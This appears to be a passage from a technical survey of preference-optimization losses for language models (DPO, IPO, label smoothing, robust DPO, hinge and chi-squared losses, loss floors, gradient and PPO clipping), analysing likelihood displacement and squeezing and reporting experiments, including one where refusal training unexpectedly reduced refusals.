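An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. The first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Training moves $h$ in the direction (0.5, −1). One unit of movement changes the logit of "Never" by −1.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 1.25, as intended, but the model also moves toward agreement because "Never" is a stronger denial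 than "No".

The real vectors have a similar geometry. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component is larger for all six pairs in the table, so a large part of each push is unrelated to the preferred token itself.

For longer responses the hidden embeddings matter as well, because each token has a different preceding text. From their analysis Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

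$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_{k}h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}}\,,\;\sum_{k'}h_{x,\,y_l^{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k}h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y^{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of $y$. The score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and a high score predicts a fall in the preferred response's probability. The score simplifies the theorem behind it, which gives each inner product a coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets every coefficient to 1 because about 69% of them were positive in practice.

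To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from two standard preference datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, each higher-scoring group had more severe displacement than the one below it, in every model they show. The preferred responses became more likely in the low-scoring groups and much less likely in the high-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so similar wording is a poor substitute for similarity inside the model.

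CHES also partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the score would be $n_wn_l-n_w^2$ for a preferred response of $n_w$ tokens and a dispreferred one of $n_l$ tokens. A 100-token preferred response and a 200-token dispreferred one would score 10,000, and swapping them would give −20,000. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B consists of a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token non-answer. A length-normalized version of CHES divides the first term by $n_wn_l$ and the second by $n_w^2$, which makes both scores in the unit-vector example zero.

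### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement can defeat the purpose of safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more. Each model generated two responses to each of about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labeled refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties.

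The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell similarly on prompts outside the training set. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. Training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pair ranked one refusal above another and gave little information about refusing. In one Llama pair, the preferred response was "I cannot write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme" and the other was "I can't help you with a pyramid scheme". After training, the model wrote the email. Pairs with two refusals usually had high length-normalized CHES scores, as did pairs with two harmful answers, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate.

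Razin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005, five times the default in Hugging Face's DPO trainer. They chose the largest rate at which the loss still ended below its starting value. A lower rate might have produced a smaller drop in the preferred response's probability with the same loss function and data.

They compared three remedies. One added an SFT loss on the preferred response. Another replaced the data with "gold" pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer, written by other models and labeled by humans. The third kept only the 5% of original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability.

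| Training | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| Original pairs plus SFT loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |

Both the SFT loss and the filtering prevented the drop in refusals under DPO, and the filtering raised the refusal rate more. But the filtered runs made the preferred responses much less likely, while the SFT runs made them more likely. The pairs left after filtering usually contrast a preferred refusal with a harmful answer, so training on them can make refusals in general more likely even if the exact preferred wording becomes less likely.

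Filtering discards 95% of the data, and when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15%, displacement again reduced refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar responses may still hold useful information, even if a margin-based loss cannot use them safely. Filtering also confounds the comparison by shortening training. With 32 pairs per update, one pass over the roughly 18 filtered pairs is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. Less training could explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not the increase that Razin and colleagues observed.

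### Squeezing toward tokens that are already likely

Another mechanism depends on how unlikely the dispreferred response is. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the squeezing effect. Consider a single prediction in which training only pushes down one token, $y_l$. A gradient step on the logits changes each of them by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,\big(\pi_i-\mathbf 1\{i=y_l\}\big)$$

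Pushing down one token raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%, and a step with $\eta=1$ pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are about 69%, 20%, 10% and 0.2%. The top token gained nine percentage points, less than one of which came from the dispreferred token. The rest came from tokens that were not in the training data. If the preferred response does depend on the second or third token, it becomes less likely too.

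The upward push on the preferred response can cancel this effect, but only where the two responses share the same preceding text. At the first token where they differ, the terms in $\pi_i$ cancel, leaving one logit higher, one lower and the rest unchanged. After that token the responses have different contexts, so the remaining tokens of the dispreferred response receive only a downward push. That push can also change probabilities in other contexts, because all contexts share the same weights.

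To see where the lost probability goes, Ren and Sutherland trained six small models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. They tracked the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO, and rephrasings of the preferred response lost probability faster than the response itself. This is evidence against the benign interpretation, in which good paraphrases absorb the lost probability.

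The gains went to the tokens that the model already favored. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the preferred response, and this sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. Supervised training raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself by less, from −130 to −90. They suggest that this concentration explains why some models repeat phrases after DPO, but they measured single next-token predictions along a given text, not repetition in freely generated text.

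Their remedy is to raise the dispreferred response's probability before DPO starts, by training on both responses during SFT. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

Squeezing is also a reason to train on the policy's own responses, since these are seldom very unlikely. But displacement was severe in the refusal experiment even though the models had generated the responses themselves. Squeezing of unlikely responses therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and similarity between the two responses has a separate effect. Some later work, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing,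 which obscures the separate role of similarity.

Research since 2024 has found the problem beyond small text models. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that process images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such pairs is small, but the updates that lower the dispreferred response's probability can still be large and noisy.

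### Whether a falling likelihood is a bad sign

The name "displacement" makes a drop in the preferred response's probability sound like a fault, and many fixes aim to keep that probability high. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether a high probability goes with better output. They trained the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the preferred response leads the rejected one by a set amount. They tried six values of each method's main setting. One of their two datasets was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs.

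One study measured quality on 433 prompts that included coding, reasoning and question answering. A reward model scored each answer and one from a competitor such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the difference between the scores gave a probability of winning. The study compared this win probability with the average log-probability per token of preferred responses in held-out pairs.

The best models were usually in the middle of the range, not at the highest preferred likelihood or the widest gap between the two responses. Under DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with declining quality after about 1,000 steps. A curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and winning with 24% lower error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26% lower for the larger one. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a curve always fits at least as well as a line and checkpoints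 from the same run are not independent. The result also depends on using a single reward model to measure quality.

The ideal likelihood of preferred responses varied with the task. Models that gave these responses lower likelihood produced more varied text, which Shi and colleagues link to better answers to unfamiliar prompts. Models that gave them higher likelihood did better on two tests of factual recall with more than 11,000 questions in total. Adding an SFT loss made little difference to quality when it left the likelihood unchanged, and could make the output worse when it raised the likelihood.

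These findings are compatible with the refusal experiment. Everyday prompts have many good answers, so probability that leaves one will often move to another. A model that moves away from a refusal may instead comply, and the 433 prompts did not test for that. The runs also used gradient clipping and early stopping, so they provide evidence about moderate falls in likelihood but little about what happens when training continues unchecked.

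Shi and colleagues propose two signs that a fall has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a drop in their entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. The second is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, so sampling picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch languages mid-text. With the hinge loss, quality could decline while entropy was still rising and only the combined probability was falling, so monitoring entropy alone would have missed the decline.

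## Label smoothing, clipped margins and loss floors

Plain DPO has no finite target margin for a pair with a single label, so it never stops increasing the margin between the two responses. Several fixes supply a finite target. Label smoothing changes the label, IPO and the hinge loss change the shape of the loss, and margin clips and loss floors cut the loss off at a chosen value. They are easiest to compare using the scaled margin, $z=\beta m$, the number inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss.

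### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed share of flipped labels and lies below one half. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the loss as a weighted sum of the DPO loss on the pair as labeled and the DPO loss on the same pair reversed:

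$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Smoothing thus adds to a single label the disagreement that more annotators might have shown, and the earlier formula for annotators who disagree gives the target:

$$\beta m^*=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the scaled target is ln 9, about 2.2. If beta is also 0.1, the target margin is about 22 nats (units of natural log-probability), which makes the odds of the preferred response over the other about 3.5 billion times what they were under the reference model. If both responses have 100 tokens and the change is spread evenly, each token's probability changes by only about 11%.

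Because $\log\sigma(-z)=\log\sigma(z)-z$, the smoothed loss also equals $-\log\sigma(z)+\varepsilon z$, which is the plain DPO loss plus a penalty of $\varepsilon$ per unit of scaled margin. At wide margins the DPO loss is almost zero and the penalty keeps growing, so the total rises again.

### Epsilon as a margin setting or a claim about the data

The target margin depends on $\varepsilon$ and beta together, and quite different settings can give the same one:

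| Beta | Epsilon | Target margin | Weight of a pair at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 22.0 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.0 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 22.0 | 0.098 |

The settings differ in how strongly training pushes the margin, but they have the same minimum on a pair labeled once. A developer who tries several values of $\varepsilon$ and keeps the best one has therefore tuned the target margin, even if the write-up describes $\varepsilon$ as a noise rate, and the chosen value is weak evidence of how many labels are wrong.

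Researchers can check a measured $\varepsilon$ by relabeling a sample of pairs. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found noise rates of 20% to 40% in preference data, with both human and model annotators. With $\beta = 0.1$, those rates correspond to target margins of 13.9 and 4.1 nats. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, which looks like a common choice, would give a much larger target margin than these measurements support.

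The conservative loss has a finite target because it replaces the exact loss under label noise with an upper bound. If labels flip at rate $\varepsilon$, the probability of observing the given label is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\sigma(-z)$. The exact loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and it keeps falling toward $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ as the margin grows. On a pair labeled once, the exact loss therefore has an infinite target, even if $\varepsilon$ is accurate. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the bound from the exact loss using Jensen's inequality.

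Smoothing can also count the same noise twice. Liang and colleagues prove that flips at rate $\eta$ move the preference probability at DPO's optimum from its true value $P^*$ to

$$P^*+(1-2P^*)\,\eta$$

If 90% of people prefer a response and 20% of labels are flipped, the model's optimal preference probability with unlimited data is 74%. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ shrinks it again, to about 64%. This matters when the policy learns from many similar pairs, because their conflicting labels already limit the margin. If the policy memorizes each pair separately, no labels conflict and only smoothing limits the margin.

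### Robust DPO makes the margin less bounded

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that undoes the noise on average. Their robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss where smoothing adds it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that labels really do flip at rate $\varepsilon$. Averaging this loss over correct and flipped labels cancels the reversed terms and leaves the DPO loss on the clean label. The same identity as before shows what happens when there is only one label to average:

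$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=-\log\sigma(z)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z$$

Widening the margin lowers this loss, whereas label smoothing adds a penalty for it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the loss is about −1.25 at a scaled margin of 10 and −12.5 at 100, and it keeps falling without bound. The plain DPO loss approaches zero, and its gradient fades. Chowdhury and colleagues' Lemma 3.2 gives the gradient weight as the plain DPO weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it never falls below that constant.

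Labeling a pair more than once can restore a minimum to the robust loss. If a share $s$ of the labels on a pair agree, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(z)=(s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, provided this fraction is below 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and 85% agreement, it is about 0.94. A pair labeled once has $s=1$, which gives 1.125, and no margin can produce a value above 1. Robust DPO therefore relies on the network to average over similar pairs. Its theory also assumes that the model's outputs are bounded, so the margin can't grow without limit. Under those assumptions, and with good coverage of the data, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, or 25 times as many at a flip rate of 40%.

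Robust DPO performed well in short runs. In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs and trained for 1,000 steps.

| Method | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| Hinge loss | 0.90 |
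| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The size of the updates could explain part of this ranking. If every method used the true flip rate, the average initial push in the correct direction would be 0.5 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It would be 0.1 for DPO on noisy labels and 0.02 for conservative DPO. An adaptive optimizer would offset some of this difference, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the noise correction from that of the larger updates. With 16 pairs per step, the run also made only 1.6 passes over the data, too few to show whether the margin would grow without bound.

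The second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data, which has an unknown noise rate. For Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the SFT model by 51%, DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%. The order was the same for GPT-2 Large. But Chowdhury and colleagues tuned $\varepsilon$ only for robust DPO. They tried four values, found that 0.1 worked best, and reused it for conservative DPO.

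### Soft labels for individual pairs

These models are now several generations old, and some later developers have replaced the single $\varepsilon$ with a separate label for each pair. Ministral 3's developers, for instance, took each pair's label, $\hat p$, from a reward model, so the target margin is wider when the preference is clearer.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different use of the same labels:

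$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,\beta m\big)$$

A soft label $\hat p$ in effect gives each pair its own beta, $\beta(2\hat p-1)$. A label of 0.95 multiplies the scaled margin by 0.9, and a label of 0.55 multiplies it by 0.1. At 0.5 the pair has no effect, whereas the smoothed loss would push its margin to zero. For any label above 0.5 the target margin is again infinite, so the soft label slows training on uncertain pairs but does not limit how large their margins can grow.

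The paper reports better text from this loss than from conservative DPO, especially when most labels indicate only modest confidence. It illustrates the difference with a toy problem with 100 actions, where the data have a peak in a low-reward region. Conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its most likely action was in that region. DPO and the geometric loss moved more probability to high-reward actions.

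The paper describes this as a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. But in the toy problem, each policy is the data distribution multiplied by the exponential of the learned reward. If the learned reward is accurate, that is the optimal policy for a KL-penalized objective with beta at 1. On this reading, conservative DPO found the optimal policy for the stated objective, and the other losses did better by exaggerating reward differences, which lowering beta would do explicitly.

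### IPO's squared loss

IPO gets its finite target from a different objective. Azar and colleagues trace DPO's overfitting to its use of log-odds, which are unbounded, so they instead maximize the probability of winning a comparison, while keeping the KL penalty. Under the optimal policy, the margin between two responses equals the difference in their average win probabilities, divided by $\beta$. That difference is at most 1, so the margin is at most $1/\beta$.

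A dataset does not contain these average chances, only single labels. Azar and colleagues therefore enter each pair twice, once in the labeled order with a target of $1/\beta$ and once reversed with a target of zero. The average of the two squared errors is, up to a constant, a squared error with its target halfway between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

(They also multiply the square by beta, which does not move the minimum.)

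Suppose a model can give only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and one always wins. In IPO, unlike in DPO, beta still affects the optimal policy, which gives the winner a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, or 62% when beta is 1 and 99.3% when beta is 0.1.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, show that IPO can also be read as classification with soft labels. The label gives the preferred response a probability of $\sigma(1/2)$, about 0.62, and the loss is the squared difference between the policy's log-odds and the label's. On a pair labeled once, IPO therefore has the same minimum as conservative DPO with $\varepsilon$ at 0.38 and the same beta. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the soft label keeps the KL penalty from vanishing, and that this does not require the squared loss.

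On this reading, comparing IPO and conservative DPO at equal beta can also mislead, because their target margins differ. With beta and $\varepsilon$ both at 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats and conservative DPO's is 22 nats. IPO would need a beta of about 0.023 to have the same target. The same beta also means different targets in two published versions of IPO, because Raheja and Pochhi print the scaled target as 1, twice the value in Azar and colleagues' loss.

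### The hinge loss

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use a loss that is exactly zero once the preferred response leads by a set amount $\delta$, and add a supervised term on a target text $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)$$

The loss has no reference model, so $\delta$ applies directly to the difference between the two log-probabilities. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1, but the change needed to reach that margin can vary widely between pairs. For example, if a 100-token response has a log-probability of −69 and a 200-token response has −139, the shorter one leads by about 70 nats. The hinge term is zero from the start if the shorter one is preferred, but if the longer one is preferred, it must gain about 71 nats on the other. A later version of the hinge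 loss, $\max(0,1-\beta m)$, measures the margin relative to the reference model and gives every pair the same target of $1/\beta$.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a finite target and a supervised term did not keep the output stable. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts. When they trained it directly on 64,000 human preferences between other models' summaries, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. Training converged when they used ranked samples from the model itself instead.

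Zhao and colleagues suspect that the other models' summaries were too unlike their own model's. The raw log-probability difference may also have contributed, because the pairs that still produce a gradient are disproportionately those in which the longer summary is preferred. They used a separate ranking model to pick a checkpoint, whose summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 24 before preference training. The ranking model ranked its summaries above human-written ones 83% of the time. The loss curve and this win rate alone would not have shown that summaries kept getting longer as training continued. The hinge loss is still used for preference training, although T5 has long been out of use for it.

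### A clipped margin with a proof behind it

Chi-squared preference optimization limits the scaled margin directly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak where the data cover few of the possible responses, and they add a chi-squared penalty to it. For a response whose probability has changed by the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, this replaces DPO's $\log\rho$ with $\phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$. The loss is

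$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(\rho_w)-\beta\phi(\rho_l)\big]\Big)$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and the clip keeps the value in brackets between $-2R$ and $2R$. (It acts on the margin, unlike the ratio clipping in PPO, a reinforcement learning method.)

The extra $\rho$ heavily penalizes large increases in probability. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 11, up to a constant factor. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

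The clip follows from the assumption that rewards are bounded. Under the optimal policy, the value in brackets equals the reward difference between the two responses, so it must lie within the clip's range. Widening the margin past $2R$ therefore cannot be an improvement. Most choices of $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ have no such justification.

Clipping the loss gives a weaker guarantee than excluding every policy whose difference in $\beta\phi$ can exceed $2R$. Huang and colleagues' bound on the policy's shortfall in reward grows with $V_{\max}$, the largest such difference that any policy under consideration can reach. Excluding those policies would keep $V_{\max}$ small, but Huang and colleagues note that this may be hard in practice, so they clip the loss, which removes the incentive to exceed $2R$ but leaves those policies available.

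### A floor under the loss

A developer can also keep training from lowering the loss below a chosen value $b$. Flooding, a technique from ordinary classification, replaces the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with $|\mathcal{L}-b|+b$, which reverses the gradient whenever $\mathcal{L}$ drops below $b$. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) reports that the floor that worked best on validation data often still let the model classify every training example correctly. This suggests that lowering the loss further once the model makes no training errors can do harm.

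In preference training, putting a loss floor on each pair amounts to setting a target margin. The DPO loss reaches a floor of 0.1 where $\sigma(z)=e^{-0.1}$, at a scaled margin $z$ of about 2.25. With $\beta=0.1$, the unscaled margin is about 22.5 nats, almost the same as the target from label smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

A floor on the average loss of a batch is much weaker. If nine pairs have a loss near zero and the tenth has a loss of 1, the average is about 0.1, so the nine margins can grow without limit while the policy gets the tenth pair wrong. When the average drops below the floor, flooding reverses the gradient for the whole batch. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy orders incorrectly, so the reversed step pushes those pairs hardest in the wrong direction.

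### Losses that go flat and losses that pull back

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes toward a wider margin at different scaled margins. A negative number means the loss pushes toward a narrower one. Epsilon is 0.1, the floors apply to each pair, and the clipped row uses DPO's ordinary scaled margin, clipped at 3.

| Loss | Scaled target | −4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
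| DPO | None | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
| Robust DPO | None | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Conservative DPO | 2.20 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| IPO, on the scaled margin | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | −3 | −7 | −19 |
| Hinge, with reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clipped margin | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor, flat below 0.1 | 2.25 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
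| Floor, flooding | 2.25 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.00005 |

The hinge loss, the clip and the flat floor stop increasing a pair's margin once it reaches the target, but they give every wider margin the same loss. A policy that gives all dispreferred responses zero probability therefore still minimizes the loss. Updates on other pairs can push a margin far past the target, and the loss does not bring it back. The clip is also flat for very negative margins, so pairs that the policy orders very wrongly get no correction.

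The conservative DPO and IPO losses rise again once the margin passes its target, so an infinite margin no longer minimizes them. Past the target, the gradient that pulls the margin back grows with distance in IPO but never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in conservative DPO. Flooding applied to each pair also pulls the margin back, but its gradient shrinks as the margin widens, so it has almost no effect on the pairs with the largest margins.

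### Why a finite target does not prevent displacement

None of this settles the common shift. Policy A from the earlier example makes the preferred response 20 times more likely than the reference model does, and policy B makes it 20 times less likely. Both have a margin of ln 10, about 2.3. With beta at 1, their losses are:

| Loss | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO, epsilon 0.1 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
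| IPO | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Hinge, with reference model | 0 | 0 |
| Chi-squared, without the clip | Below 0.00000001 | 0.091 |
| Chi-squared, clipped at 2 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Changing $\varepsilon$ or beta does not make conservative DPO or IPO distinguish between the two policies. With IPO's beta at about 0.22, for example, both policies minimize the loss exactly, so the loss does not push training away from B once it gets there.

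Chi-squared preference optimization is the exception, because $\phi$ contains the ratio itself as well as its logarithm. A common shift changes the difference between the two ratios, so the unclipped loss is lower for A. But if the largest reward is 1, clipping reduces both policies to the same value.

IPO is therefore a doubtful remedy for likelihood displacement, although Raheja and Pochhi's 2026 survey lists it as one, along with regularization. They give no argument for this. They attribute displacement to an asymmetry in DPO's gradient, in which the loss is more sensitive to the dispreferred response when the preferred one is more likely. They state this for log-probabilities, which is false because the loss is equally sensitive to both. It is true for the probabilities themselves, where the sensitivities differ by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. But every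 loss that depends only on the margin, including IPO, has this same factor.

A better argument for IPO is that a smaller target margin leaves less room for displacement. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the preferred response lost 0.6 nats for every 1.8 nats of margin. If that ratio held throughout training, the response would lose about 1.7 nats by the time the margin reached IPO's target of 5, and about 7.3 nats by the time it reached conservative DPO's target of 22. But any method that stops at a margin of 5 would have the same benefit, and the preferred response can lose much more per nat of margin than in this example. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the preferred responses lost more log-probability under IPO than under DPO in both models.

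## Gradient clipping, ratio clipping and early stopping

Gradient clipping, a low learning rate, a larger beta and early stopping can prevent extreme margins under the plain DPO loss by limiting how far training moves the policy. None of them gives the loss a finite target margin, so they don't change its degenerate optima.

### Clipping the gradient

Gradient clipping shortens any update that is too long. If the gradient $g$ of a batch is longer than a threshold $c$, the training code replaces it with

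$$g\cdot\frac{c}{\|g\|}$$

With the common threshold of 1, gradient clipping shrinks a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and keeps its direction. It never turns a nonzero gradient into zero, so it doesn't add or remove minima.

Gradient clipping can change where training on small batches settles. Suppose that at the loss's minimum, nine batches in ten have a gradient of −1 and the tenth has a gradient of 9. The average is zero, so without clipping the policy would stay there. Clipping at 1 reduces the 9 to 1, which makes the average −0.8, and the policy drifts away from the minimum. In preference training, the clipped batch may well contain the pairs that the policy orders most incorrectly, because DPO gives those pairs the most weight.

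Gradient clipping does little about the unbounded margin. A pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows, so when margins are already extreme, gradients tend to be too small to trigger the clip. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) make a similar point in *Gradient-Gated DPO* about the squeezing effect, which can occur without a large gradient.

Adaptive optimizers further weaken the effect of clipping. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so halving every gradient barely changes the steps. With Adam, clipping mainly guards against a single batch whose gradient is much larger than recent ones.

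### Learning rate and beta as speed limits

With Adam, the learning rate limits updates more directly, because each weight usually moves by at most about that much per step. But a low learning rate doesn't guarantee a small change in the policy. Mouiche and Bahi used 0.0000005, half the default in Hugging Face's DPO trainer, for five or six passes over the data. In one of their models, the log-probability of preferred responses still fell by 11.9 on average.

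Beta limits only the speed of training toward a degenerate optimum, as Fisch and colleagues point out, but a simplified case shows how strong this limit can be. Take one pair, plain gradient descent with very small steps, and assume that the difference between the two responses' gradients keeps a constant length. The training time needed to reach a margin $m$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{e^{\beta m}+\beta m-1}{\beta^2}$$

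The table gives the time needed to reach a margin of 30 nats, relative to the time at a beta of 0.1.

| Beta | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative training time | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.6 | 5,900 |

At a beta of 0.5, no realistic run would get there, although the loss still falls with every increase in the margin. By the same formula, once the margin is wide at a beta of 0.1, training ten times as long adds only about 23 nats to it, so the exact stopping point can matter little. Adam makes this slowdown less reliable because it scales shrinking gradients back up.

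### PPO's clipped ratio

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long used in RLHF, has a different kind of clip. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to let a policy take several gradient steps on the same batch of its own samples. The training code keeps a snapshot $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ of the policy that generated the batch. It also gives each token an advantage $A$, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. For each token it then maximizes

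$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

where 0.8 and 1.2 are the usual limits. Suppose that a token had a probability of 0.10 in the snapshot and has an advantage of 1.

1. Before the first step, the ratio $\rho$ is 1 and the clip has no effect.
2. The first step raises the probability to 0.115. The ratio is 1.15, and the objective still pushes it up.
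3. The second step raises the probability to 0.125. The ratio is 1.25, so the objective stays at 1.2 and this token no longer contributes to the gradient.
4. The policy generates a new batch, and the snapshot is now the current policy. The token starts again from 0.125, and the objective can push it up to 0.15.

The ratio in step 3 ended above its limit. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that clipping the objective does not keep the ratio itself within the range. Updates for other tokens can move it further out, and the flat objective has no gradient to bring it back.

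For a token with a negative advantage, clipping removes the gradient that lowers the token's probability once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio has risen to 3, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the token's gradient is weighted three times as heavily as at a ratio of 1. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) identifies this as the one case in which PPO leaves the update unbounded.

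Step 4 is the main difference between PPO's clip and a margin clip. The margin clip in chi-squared preference optimization compares the policy with a frozen reference model, so it limits how much total change the loss rewards. PPO's clip compares the policy with a snapshot of itself that is updated each round. If a token's probability rose by the full 20% in each of ten rounds, it would go from 0.10 to 0.62. PPO therefore needs something else, usually the KL penalty, to limit the policy's total distance from the reference model.

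### How often the clip is active

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on small networks that learned seven simulated robotics tasks from scratch. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without any clip or penalty. The second average is negative because the unclipped policy became much worse than random on one task.

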